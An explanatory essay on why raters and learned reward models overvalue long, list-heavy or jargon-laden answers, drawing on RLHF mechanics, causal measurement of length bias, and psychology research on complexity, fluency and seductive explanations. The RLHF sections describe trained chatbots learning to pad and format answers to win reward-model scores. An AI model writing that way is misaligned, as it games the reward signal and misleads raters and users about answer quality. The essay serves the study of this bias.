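# Why raters reward surface complexity and how that biases learned reward models

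## Preference data, reward models and surface complexity

A reward model is a language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, which should be higher when the answer is better. Chatbot developers rely on reward models because a program can't check the answers to most requests, such as a letter of condolence, the way it can check arithmetic or code. So developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

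Reward models often score long, heavily formatted or technical answers higher than their content warrants, and a chatbot trained on those scores learns to write that way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that four reward models favoured padded answers more often than human readers did.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose someone asks why their home-made bread comes out dense, and the model writes two answers.

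The plain one reads: "The dough probably hasn't risen for long enough. A cool kitchen can double the rising time a recipe gives, so it's better to wait until the dough has doubled in size before baking."

The elaborate one reads: "Bread density is a multifactorial outcome. Key considerations: (1) fermentation dynamics; (2) gluten network development; (3) hydration parameters; (4) the thermal profile of the oven. Optimising each of these factors holistically will support a lighter loaf with a more open crumb structure."

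A rater reads both answers and picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that many rating interfaces ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly discard the strength and keep only the choice. They store the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer as a preference pair, which doesn't record the rater's reasons. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, with the chosen one merely less so. Raters also work under instructions and time pressure, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they may reward a false answer for sounding confident. In this example, the rater has a long queue and picks the elaborate answer.

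The reward model now has to turn many such choices into scores. The standard bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into strengths. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent, a difference of 2 gives 88 percent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, because only the differences matter. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

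To build the reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that outputs one number. They then train it on the preference pairs to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point lower. Training on the bread pair raises the elaborate answer's score relative to the plain one's.

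The penalty depends only on the scores, so any feature that helps distinguish winners from losers can lower it, whether that feature is correct advice or numbered points. For example, raters might compare 100 pairs of equally good answers, where only one answer in each pair has a list, and pick the one with the list 60 times. The reward model that best fits these choices gives lists a bonus equal to the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41 points, even though the lists made no answer better.

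### From a score to a trained model

The language model being trained is called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without a constraint, the policy can end up producing repetitive or nonsensical text that scores well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. A setting called β controls how heavily drift is penalized.

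*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on the ideal result of this trade-off, in which the trained policy's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β). Suppose two answers were equally likely at the start, and one gets the 0.41-point list bonus. With β at 1, the answer with the list becomes one and a half times as likely as the other, which matches the raters' 60–40 split. With β at 0.1, it becomes about 58 times as likely, and the policy writes the list 98 percent of the time. Actual training runs may stop short of this ideal, but the calculation shows how a mild preference in the data can become a strong one in the policy.

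Developers have other ways of using the same material:

- **Best-of-n selection** involves no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the top one.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** does without a separate reward model. It adjusts the policy on the preference pairs themselves, making each chosen answer more likely relative to the starting model and each rejected answer less so by comparison. The shift in log-probability, multiplied by β, takes the place of the score in the Bradley-Terry formula, so whatever bias the pairs contain still has a way in.
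- **LLM judges** are general-purpose language models that receive a question, two answers and instructions for comparing them. Developers use them to rank finished chatbots and, more and more, to produce preference pairs without human raters. Lambert reprints the judging prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, and it includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." Its designers had evidently seen the problem coming.

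Lambert also asked two versions of Tülu 3, a family of openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI, what RLHF is. The version from before preference training answered in four paragraphs of prose. The version from after it gave a longer answer with three lists, which had thirteen items in total, most under bold labels. Lambert judges the information in the two answers to be similar. The added formatting appeared even though the developers had used a variant of DPO that controls for length. One pair of answers is weak evidence about models in general, though most people who have used a chatbot will recognise the second style.

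### What counts as surface complexity

Surface complexity means the features that make an answer look elaborate, whether or not it is correct or useful. Researchers measure it fairly crudely. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) computes its measures directly from the text, while Bharadwaj and colleagues also ask a language model to label each answer. The bread answers differ on every measure relevant here.

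| Feature | How researchers measure it | Elaborate bread answer compared with the plain one |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, or tokens (the word pieces that models process) | 38 words against 29 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines, or a yes/no label | Four numbered points against none |
| Rare or technical words | A yes/no label for jargon, or a score for variety of vocabulary | "Multifactorial" and "hydration parameters" against kitchen words |
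| Number of claims | A label for many broad statements in place of a few specific ones | Four factors named and none explained, against one cause with a remedy |

These measures need care because a list is appropriate when the user asked for one, and technical terms suit a technical question. When they label training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues record whether the question called for either. Variety of vocabulary is only a rough measure of difficulty, since a text can use many different words that are all easy.

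The plain answer has less surface complexity but more depth. It names a cause, gives a reason for it and tells the baker what to do next, while the elaborate answer lists four things that could be wrong with any loaf and leaves the baker no closer to fixing theirs. But depth often takes more words. If the plain answer also said that dough needs longer when a finger's dent springs straight back, it would be both longer and better. A rater who prefers this extended version to the original has made no mistake, and a reward model that scores it higher has learned something useful.

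### Why a correlation is not enough

Overvaluation means giving an answer a higher score, or more votes, for a surface feature that doesn't make it more correct or useful. The definition includes usefulness because form can itself help the reader. Six assembly steps, for example, are easier to follow as a numbered list than as a paragraph, so someone who prefers the list for that reason isn't overvaluing it.

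Most of the easily available evidence shows only that longer answers tend to win, which is weaker than the definition requires. Chen and colleagues give a careful example from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. In the part they analysed, 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each prompt, and the analysis compares only answers to the same prompt, so a hard question or a generous rater cannot distort the result. Of the twelve text features studied, length had the strongest link with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, after controlling for the other features, the model that wrote it and its position on the screen. People also tended to judge their chosen answer more factual and informative when it was longer than its rivals.

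Raters may have taken length as a sign of substance, or the longer answers may have had more substance. The second explanation is quite plausible for this dataset because the median answer was only 57 words, and at that length an extra sentence will often add a fact. The statistical controls do not settle which explanation is right. The analysis controls for informational density, measured as the count of numbers and names per 100 words, but that count had almost no association with how factual people found an answer. It is therefore a poor measure of content, and controlling for it leaves most differences in content unaccounted for.

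Reward models raise the same difficulty, but the remedy is easier to apply because a reward model can score any number of rewritten answers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a naive quantity from a causal one. The naive quantity is the average score of answers that have a feature minus the average score of answers that lack it, which mixes the effect of the feature with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. The causal quantity is the average change in score when an answer gains the feature and is otherwise unchanged. To estimate it, *RATE* has a language model rewrite each answer to change the feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. It compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, because the language model also makes other improvements as it rewrites. If the first rewrite corrected typing errors, for example, a comparison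 with the original would attribute the effect of better spelling to the feature.

They first tested the method where they could be confident of the answer, by adding typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. In the naive comparison, the reward model appeared to penalise opening with a vowel, though the first letter should not matter. The double rewrite gave an effect close to zero. On real reward models and features, the naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than the causal ones, which is a good reason to distrust raw correlations. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement, but that goes further than the evidence allows, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrite and still found that reward models favoured the longer version.

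Pairs of this kind, two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature, are called counterfactual pairs. They are the best test available, but it is hard to change an answer's length without changing its substance. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their method with a one-line answer about the benefits of exercise and a padded version that mentions jogging, cycling and a minimum of 30 minutes a day. A reader could reasonably want to know the 30-minute minimum, so the padded version adds substance as well as length.

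It is also hard to say what "substance" covers. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it carries no further information about an answer's true quality once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Whether length counts as spurious can therefore depend on which features are listed. If the list omits the number of relevant facts, length will look like a genuine sign of quality because it stands in for that number, but much of its apparent contribution may disappear once the number is added.

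Bharadwaj and colleagues use human judgment as the standard. They show people the same counterfactual pairs and count how often a reward model disagrees with the majority. This measures whether the model differs from human preferences, but it cannot detect an error that people and the model share. A reward model that copied its raters perfectly would pass even if the raters were easily impressed.

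One question is whether raters overvalue elaborate answers when the content is no better. If they do, psychology may explain why. Another is whether reward models overvalue such answers more than the raters whose choices they learned from, which would mean that training the reward model adds to the bias. The last is whether corrections work. Developers can easily penalize length, but Lamparth and colleagues found that a policy under such a penalty wrote shorter answers and became overconfident.

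## What experimental aesthetics found about complexity and liking

People may pick elaborate answers partly because they enjoy complexity, at least up to a point. Psychologists have tested that idea on shapes, pictures and music since the nineteenth century, in a field called experimental aesthetics. One of its founders, Gustav Fechner, argued in 1876 that people tolerate moderate levels of stimulation more often, and for longer, than very low or very high levels. Daniel Berlyne later proposed a mechanism to explain this in *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity* (1960) and *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971). His theory became the best known in the field, and researchers still argue over it.

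### Berlyne's theory

Berlyne started with properties he called collative, mainly novelty, uncertainty, conflict and complexity. He chose the name because people notice these properties by collating, or comparing, things. A tune is novel only compared with the tunes a listener already knows. A picture is complex if it has many different parts that don't easily group together.

Such properties arouse the person who perceives them, and Berlyne called a stimulus's power to do this its arousal potential. Loudness and brightness also add to it, as do associations with things that matter to the person. But Berlyne expected the collative properties to contribute most, as Marin, Lampatz and colleagues explain in *Berlyne Revisited* (2016).

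The next step goes from arousal potential to pleasure. Berlyne supposed that the brain has a reward system and an aversion system, and that both respond more strongly as arousal potential rises. The aversion system has the higher threshold, according to the summary in *Modeling Emotions Associated With Novelty at Variable Uncertainty Levels*, so a weak stimulus sets off only the reward system. If a stands for arousal potential, then

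Liking(a) = Reward(a) − Aversion(a)

The table below works this out with invented numbers. Reward starts once arousal potential passes 1, grows by one point per unit and stops at 6. Aversion starts only once arousal potential passes 5, but it grows by two points per unit.

| Arousal potential | Reward | Aversion | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
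| 7 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

Liking climbs to a peak at 5 and then falls until the stimulus becomes unpleasant. This inverted-U curve is also known as the Wundt curve, after Wilhelm Wundt, who described a similar one in 1874 for the pleasantness of stimuli of different intensities. Besides the higher threshold, the fall requires that aversion grow faster than reward once it has started, or that reward level off.

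Because the contributions to arousal potential add up, the theory predicts that the best amount of complexity falls as novelty rises. With the numbers above, the best amount is four units if novelty supplies one, but two if novelty supplies three. People should therefore like a complex piece of music more as it becomes familiar, and tire quickly of a simple one.

Berlyne also held that pleasure comes from either a rise or a fall in arousal. Brattico, Brattico and Vuust (2017), in *Global Sensory Qualities and Aesthetic Experience in Music*, explain that surprise and ambiguity can please by raising arousal, while repetition and familiarity can please by lowering it. Allowing both directions makes the theory more flexible but harder to test.

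### Measuring complexity

To test the curve, researchers need a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on whether people like the image. They can ask people to rate each image from, say, 1 for very simple to 9 for very complex, or they can compress the image file and see how large it remains. Compression saves space by describing repetition briefly, so an image of one plain circle becomes a very small file, while an image of thousands of small circles in different greys stays large. The compressed size is a rough stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the image.

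For simple abstract patterns, the two methods agree closely. Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, found a correlation of 0.95 between people's complexity ratings and file size. (A correlation, written r, is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a perfect opposite.) The methods agree less well elsewhere. Van Geert and Wagemans (2018), in their review *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, point out that people perceive less complexity when they detect some organisation, and that individuals differ in which features they count. File size also doesn't reflect meaning, so a page of random letters makes a larger compressed file than a page of philosophy. The problem is worse for music. Güçlütürk and van Lier (2019), in *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music*, knew of no computed measure that agreed very well with listeners' ratings,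 and used the ratings.

Van Geert and Wagemans recommend keeping complexity, the quantity and variety of information, apart from order, the way that information is organised. The distinction matters because people seem to like having both. In an experiment from 1968 that Van Geert and Wagemans describe, Eisenman and Gellens showed people figures that varied in symmetry and in number of corners. People strongly preferred figures with many corners and a symmetrical shape to any other combination. (Numbered lists and headings add order as well as extra elements, so calling them "complexity" is a simplification.)

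Early formulas for aesthetic value disagreed about whether complexity raises or lowers it. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed that aesthetic value equals order divided by complexity, so complexity always counts against a design. The psychologist Hans Eysenck instead multiplied order by complexity, so complexity helps whenever a design has some order. Neither formula predicts that liking peaks at an intermediate level of complexity.

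Complexity also comes in several kinds. Nadal and colleagues found preliminary evidence in 2010 that people's appreciation of an image rose with the number and variety of its elements, but followed an inverted U for asymmetry and a U for disorganisation. An older study by Rump found that people who liked one kind of complexity were no more likely than others to like another kind. Two sound experiments can therefore reach different results if they vary different kinds of complexity.

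### Tests of the curve

The tally most favourable to the inverted U comes from music. In *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, Chmiel and Schubert (2017) reviewed 57 studies from the previous 115 years and judged 50 compatible with that pattern, five mixed and two incompatible.

Chmiel and Schubert's result is less decisive than it sounds. They count studies of familiarity as well as complexity, and they compare them with what they call a segmented curve. A study in which liking only rises can count as compatible, on the assumption that all its music lay before the peak, and so can one in which liking only falls, on the assumption that its music lay beyond the peak. That is a reasonable way to read any single study, but few results could contradict a curve that can rise, fall or do both.

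Results for pictures and objects vary more. Van Geert and Wagemans list inverted Us for drawings of house fronts and for random shapes, a steady rise in liking with complexity for snowflakes and textures, and a U for solid objects, where people liked moderate complexity least.

Martindale, Moore and Borkum (1990) ran seven experiments to test three predictions of Berlyne's theory: that liking is an inverted-U function of arousal potential, that increasing one source of arousal potential lowers the amount of the others that people like best, and that collative properties such as complexity affect liking most. The experiments gave little support to the third prediction. Van Geert and Wagemans cite them among studies in which meaning influenced liking most. Berlyne's theory allowed for meaning, since associations contribute to arousal potential, but gave it a smaller role.

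A 1964 experiment by Munsinger and Kessen shows how meaning can also disturb the curve. Their results mostly fitted an inverted U, but people liked the most complex shapes far more than the curve predicted. People also judged those shapes much more meaningful than the moderately complex ones, which could explain the exception.

Results also depend on whether the researcher asks about beauty, pleasantness or liking, and many researchers have picked one without saying why. To compare the three, Marin and colleagues showed 206 women photographs, cartoon versions of those photographs, or paintings, and asked each woman for only one of these ratings. In a second experiment, 77 women without musical training did the same for 92 short excerpts of nineteenth-century piano music. The table shows how each rating related to complexity, after controlling for how familiar the work seemed.

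| What people rated | Paintings | Piano music |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | Rose with complexity (0.26) | Inverted U |
| Pleasantness | No clear relation (−0.16) | Fell with complexity (−0.26) |
| Liking | No relation (0.02) | Rose with complexity (0.29) |

Only one of the six cells shows Berlyne's curve, which explained about 11 percent of the variation in beauty ratings before controlling for familiarity. For photographs and cartoons, complexity had no clear relation to any of the three ratings. These are small effects in an all-female sample, and another set of paintings or music might produce a different pattern. Still, a researcher who asked only about beauty in the piano music would have confirmed Berlyne's curve, while one who asked only about pleasantness would have concluded that people prefer simplicity.

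### Individual differences behind the average

Most of these results are averages over people, and the average may not describe any individual. To check this, Güçlütürk and colleagues generated 144 greyscale images by computer, each a square filled with circles, hexagons, squares or triangles in random shades. Some images had a few large shapes with smaller ones fitted around them, while others had up to 5,000 small ones. Thirty people saw every image for one second and rated how much they liked it, then went through the images again and rated their complexity. Averaged over everyone, liking followed an inverted U as complexity increased, much as Berlyne would have expected.

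The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group participants with similar ratings. They tried two to eight groups, and two gave the clearest separation. As complexity rose, liking fell among 20 of the participants (r = −0.79) and rose among the other ten (r = 0.87). Both groups gave the images similar complexity ratings, so they seem to have perceived complexity similarly but felt differently about it. A statistical model with a separate straight line for each group also fitted the ratings better than a single curve for everyone.

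Opposed tastes can produce a hump in the average ratings. Suppose the 20 people rate simple, medium and complex images 7, 6 and 2, while the ten rate them 2, 6 and 7. Nobody likes the medium images best, yet the averages are 5.3, 6.0 and 3.7. This happens only because the ratings don't change evenly from one step to the next. Two straight lines would average to another straight line, so the two-line model can't produce a hump unless at least one group's line bends.

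The study has other limitations. The images differed mainly in complexity and shape, so any groups the algorithm found were likely to differ in their taste for complexity. The two large correlations describe group averages, which hide the inconsistency of individual raters. Güçlütürk and colleagues call the study exploratory, and 30 people is a small sample for estimating how common each taste is.

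In the larger 2019 music study, Güçlütürk and van Lier reanalysed the ratings that 353 online workers had given to 25 short excerpts, from bluegrass and heavy metal to avant-garde classical music. Another 40 people had rated the excerpts' complexity. As with the images, the workers separated best into two groups whose tastes were opposed, with 190 tending to prefer the more complex songs and 163 the simpler ones. But this time the average over everyone showed no significant inverted U.

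Those tastes leave much of the variation in listeners' ratings unexplained. Agreement between listeners, on a measure where 1 means identical ratings, was 0.10 in the whole sample and 0.20 and 0.24 within the two groups. The people who preferred complex songs were younger on average (31 against 37) and more often men. But a model using age, gender and two measures of thinking style and personality put only 64 percent of people in the right group, compared with 54 percent if everyone were assigned to the larger group.

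Some people do seem to prefer the middle. Güçlütürk and van Lier cite an experiment by Spehar and colleagues, using fractal-like images, that found four groups: those whose liking rose along the scale, those whose liking fell, those who preferred the middle and those with no particular preference. So averaging can't be the whole source of the inverted U, although *Liking versus Complexity* comes close to suggesting that it is. Grzywacz and Aleem (2022) similarly found, in a review of research on sight and hearing called *Does Amount of Information Support Aesthetic Values?*, that the amount of information people prefer is highly individual, but that people tend to resist too much entropy, or unpredictability.

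### Processing fluency and the pleasure-interest model

Ease of processing may explain liking if arousal does not. In the main statement of this idea, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) argue that people enjoy the ease of perceiving or understanding something, which psychologists call processing fluency. They define beauty as a pleasurable experience "not mediated by intervening reasoning". The theory accounts for the appeal of symmetry, sharp contrast and familiarity, all of which make perception easier. Some physical evidence also supports it. Husselman, Filho and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation*, cite recordings of facial muscles in which easily processed images produced more activity in a muscle used for smiling, but not in one used for frowning.

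In its basic form, fluency theory implies that liking falls steadily as complexity rises. This fits the 20 people who preferred simple images, but not the ten who preferred complex ones, as Güçlütürk and colleagues acknowledge. Fluency theorists can explain why liking sometimes peaks at moderate complexity. When a picture is very simple, people can see why it is easy to take in, so they don't treat the ease as a sign that they like it. As complexity increases, the source of the ease becomes less obvious and liking rises, until the picture becomes hard to process and liking falls. This still doesn't explain people whose liking keeps rising with complexity.

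*Less is more* (Tang, Cunningham and Walther, 2025) compared how much people enjoyed photographs with how much energy the brain used to process them. The enjoyment ratings came from 1,118 people and covered 4,914 photographs, with about 50 ratings for each. The brain scans came from four other people who had viewed photographs from the same collection. The scans track the supply of oxygenated blood, which the researchers treat as a measure of energy use. In six of the eight visual areas examined, photographs that took more energy to process had lower enjoyment ratings.

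The relation is very weak, though, with correlations in those six areas from about −0.03 to −0.10. Even the strongest accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in enjoyment. Tang and colleagues also ran the photographs through an image-recognition network and counted the active units as a proxy for energy use. This count had a correlation of −0.16 with enjoyment. Neither result shows that higher energy use makes people enjoy an image less, since images that take more energy to process may differ in other ways. Tang and colleagues suggest that the inverted U could come from a balance between the benefit of stimulation and the energy needed for processing, but they tested only the energy side.

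Graf and Landwehr's 2015 pleasure-interest model keeps the idea of fluency but also accounts for people who enjoy difficulty. In this model, a viewer first reacts automatically and finds a picture pleasant if it is easy to take in. If it is difficult and the viewer wants something to think about, they examine it deliberately. If they then make sense of it, they find it interesting and come to like it. Otherwise they stay confused. Complexity should therefore increase liking only when the viewer's effort leads to understanding.

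Ball and colleagues tested this with abstract art in an earlier study, which Husselman and colleagues describe. They varied complexity and meaningfulness independently, with five levels of meaningfulness. At the three highest levels, people rated complex works more beautiful than simple ones. At the two lowest, complexity made no significant difference. This matches the model's prediction and fits the older finding that meaning can matter more than complexity.

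The 2024 test gives weaker support than its title suggests. Husselman and colleagues showed 27 photographs of street art to 16 people in each of two experiments. People liked the complex, meaningful pictures most and the simple, less meaningful ones least. But complexity and meaningfulness increased together across the three sets of pictures, so we can't tell which of them people were responding to. The analysis also treats the nine ratings each person gave in a set as if they came from nine different people, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

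In the second experiment, people rated each picture after six seconds and again after ten more. If reflection turns difficulty into liking, the extra time should have raised liking most for the complex pictures, but liking rose by about the same amount for all three sets. Husselman and colleagues suggest that having to look longer may have led people to search for meaning even in simple pictures, or that the first rating may have influenced the second. Either is possible, but they designed the experiment to reveal the model's two stages, and the liking ratings did not show them.

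### Arousal and interest

The part of Berlyne's theory that says people find complex things more arousing has held up well. In experiments by Marin and colleagues, the correlation between complexity and reported arousal was about 0.85 for piano music, just under 0.5 for paintings, and 0.23 to 0.37 for photographs and cartoons.

The evidence is weakest for the step from arousal to liking. People found the more arousing paintings less pleasant (−0.56), but no less beautiful. Listeners found more arousing piano music less pleasant but liked it more. Marin and colleagues acknowledge that research on the nervous system has not supported Berlyne's particular concept of arousal, though they think arousal still deserves study. Chmiel and Schubert defend the inverted U as a description of the data but concede that the arousal theory behind it may have scientific problems.

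Some theorists now derive the curve without assuming any bodily arousal. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* (2025) uses information gain, the amount by which an observation changes someone's beliefs. A fully expected event changes beliefs little, and a moderately surprising one changes them more. Under the model's assumptions, an extremely surprising event also changes them little, which produces a hump. The calculation shows that curiosity about information could produce Berlyne's curve, but not that it does so in people.

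In his own experiments in the 1960s, Berlyne found that people rated more complex things as more interesting but less pleasing. He took this as a sign that people have two motives for looking at things, to gain information and to enjoy the experience.

The newer studies support the link with interest less than they might seem to. Husselman and colleagues labelled their pictures low, moderate and high in "interest", but they based the labels on ratings of complexity and meaningfulness and never asked viewers how interested they were. Tang and colleagues note that ratings of interest and pleasure tend to be highly correlated, which makes Berlyne's contrast between the two less clear. Complexity probably does make things more interesting, but recent evidence is stronger for its effect on reported arousal. Whether people also like the more complex thing depends on the person and on how the question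 is worded.

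## Why readers take length and technical language as signs of quality

People can also prefer an elaborate answer, even if they don't enjoy it, because they take its length and technical language as signs of quality. Someone who has never baked can't judge whether slow rising or "fermentation dynamics" explains a dense loaf, but can easily see that one answer names four factors and the other names one. Knowledgeable people often have more to say and use the terms of their field, so the reader may guess that the longer, more technical answer comes from a better-informed source. Psychologists use the word "cue" for an easily seen feature like this that tends to accompany something harder to see. Unlike a liking for complex pictures, which is a matter of taste, a guess about quality can be wrong.

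### When the guess is reasonable

A cue is useful to the extent that it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

Odds that the answer is right, given the cue = odds before seeing the cue × P(cue if right) / P(cue if wrong)

Suppose half of all answers are right, and that a detailed explanation accompanies 60 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. An answer with a detailed explanation then has a 67 percent chance of being right, so a reader who can't check the answer is right to trust it more. Now suppose the writer can produce a detailed explanation for any answer without effort, and always does. An answer with a detailed explanation now has only a 50 percent chance of being right, but a reader who keeps the old habit will still feel 67 percent sure.

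Readers have some reason for this habit when the writer is human. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) points out that vocabulary correlates with intelligence, and cites Pennebaker and King (1999), who found that students who used more long words in their assignments also had higher test scores and exam grades. Readers also expect writers to be as plain as the subject allows, so difficult wording can suggest a difficult idea. These links are weaker for language models, which can write a fluent page supporting a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

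People also seem to give an explanation some credit for being long or looking scientific when they don't need those cues to judge it, such as when they notice that it is circular and should mark it down. *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites experiments in which people preferred longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and even explanations that added only an empty label for the thing they were supposed to explain.

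### Padding and irrelevant neuroscience

The best-known experiments on this question include bad explanations that a careful reader could recognize as bad without any special knowledge. One example concerns the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation is that they have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one is that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues added remarks about neuroscience to explanations like these, such as that brain scans traced the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This doesn't help explain the effect, and experts thought such remarks made the good explanations worse. But people without neuroscience training found the explanations more satisfying with the remarks,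 especially the bad explanations.

The added neuroscience also made the explanations longer, so the extra length might have raised the ratings. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, separated the two effects by padding the plain explanations with superfluous psychological wording and shortening the neuroscience ones to match, which gave long and short versions of each kind. Students and online workers then rated explanations of four phenomena from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying).

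| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation against circular one | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With irrelevant neuroscience against without | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long against short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |

Padding and neuroscience each raised ratings by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and neither effect depended on the other. Together, these small effects were nearly two-thirds as large as the effect of replacing a circular explanation with a real one.

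The length result is less reliable than the average suggests. It was statistically clear for only one of the four phenomena. Women rated long explanations well above short ones (0.38 against −0.03), while men rated them about the same (0.27 against 0.33). Weisberg and colleagues had not expected this difference and do not explain it, so it may be due to chance. The sample size is also inconsistent, at 322 in the abstract but 381 in the description of the method.

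Their second study is closer to how raters produce preference pairs. About 255 people saw a good and a circular explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or said that the two were equal. They picked the good explanation on 63.5 percent of trials when neither explanation included neuroscience, 72.0 percent when both did, and 51.7 percent when only the circular one did. Even the lowest figure is above the 33 percent expected from random choice among three options. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to only the circular explanation made people worse at choosing but did not reverse their preference.

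The drop came mainly from the undergraduates, some of whom described the inference. One wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Other participants saw the problem, including an online worker who dismissed the mention of the frontal lobes as "mumbo jumbo".

A third study tested whether technical vocabulary was responsible for the effect. Some people read explanations that mentioned "brain scans" and a "visual area", while others read versions with terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe". Both versions had an average rating of about 0.29, compared with −0.03 from participants in the first study who read explanations without neuroscience. The technical terms added nothing to the effect of mentioning the brain in ordinary words. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that readers may take brain activity as an additional cause, or may think an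 explanation is better when it draws on a more fundamental science. In either case, people would be responding to what looked like extra content. Jargon may still raise ratings in other subjects, since Weisberg and colleagues also cite an experiment by Eriksson in which irrelevant mathematics raised people's opinion of research.

In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) asked whether expertise protects readers from this effect. In their preregistered online study, 430 people rated explanations of phenomena from the set of 18 used in the 2008 experiments. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89, and circular ones 0.20. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise.

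In the study's statistical model, irrelevant neuroscience about doubled the odds of a higher rating from someone one standard deviation below average in expertise, which is roughly a person with only a high school diploma. Replacing a circular explanation with a good one also about doubled the odds. For someone one standard deviation above average, the neuroscience slightly lowered the odds. The effect of irrelevant technical language can therefore depend on how well the rater knows the subject.

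Expertise did less to help people tell good explanations from circular ones. Väth and colleagues had predicted that experts would see a larger difference between the two, but found no clear evidence of it. Some people with years in academic neuroscience gave circular explanations 2 or 3 points. The study recruited far fewer than the planned 1,000 participants, which makes it harder to rule out effects it didn't find.

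In a separate classroom exercise, they had 887 biology and biochemistry students each rate one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and made little difference to the circular one. The exercise covered only one phenomenon, though, and ratings in the online study varied about as much between phenomena as between good and circular explanations. However, Väth and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant positive effect among laypeople.

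### Explanations of a language model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how strongly people believed an answer, rather than how satisfied they were with its explanation. Participants saw a question, a language model's answer and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions from subjects such as physics and world history.

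Most participants had little chance of checking the multiple-choice answers. When asked for their own choice, they picked the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they picked a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer was right 39 percent of the time.

The two main experiments had 301 participants, 179 of whom took part in the one that varied explanation length. It paired each of three lengths with each of three levels of expressed certainty. The briefest explanations stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Short ones added a reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, while long ones had a median of 64 to 115.

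People became more confident with each increase in length. Steyvers and colleagues report Bayes factors for these differences, not standardised effect sizes. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there isn't. It was 25 for long against short explanations, and over 100 for short explanations against bare statements of certainty. Confidence therefore very likely differed in both comparisons, but these figures don't show by how much.

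The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The Bayes factor was 0.23, which favours no difference by about four to one.

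The long explanations probably contained more reasons as well as more words, since the researchers obtained the short ones by telling the model to use as few words as possible. Participants may have found the extra reasons convincing. But the model argued for its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and participants couldn't tell which arguments to believe.

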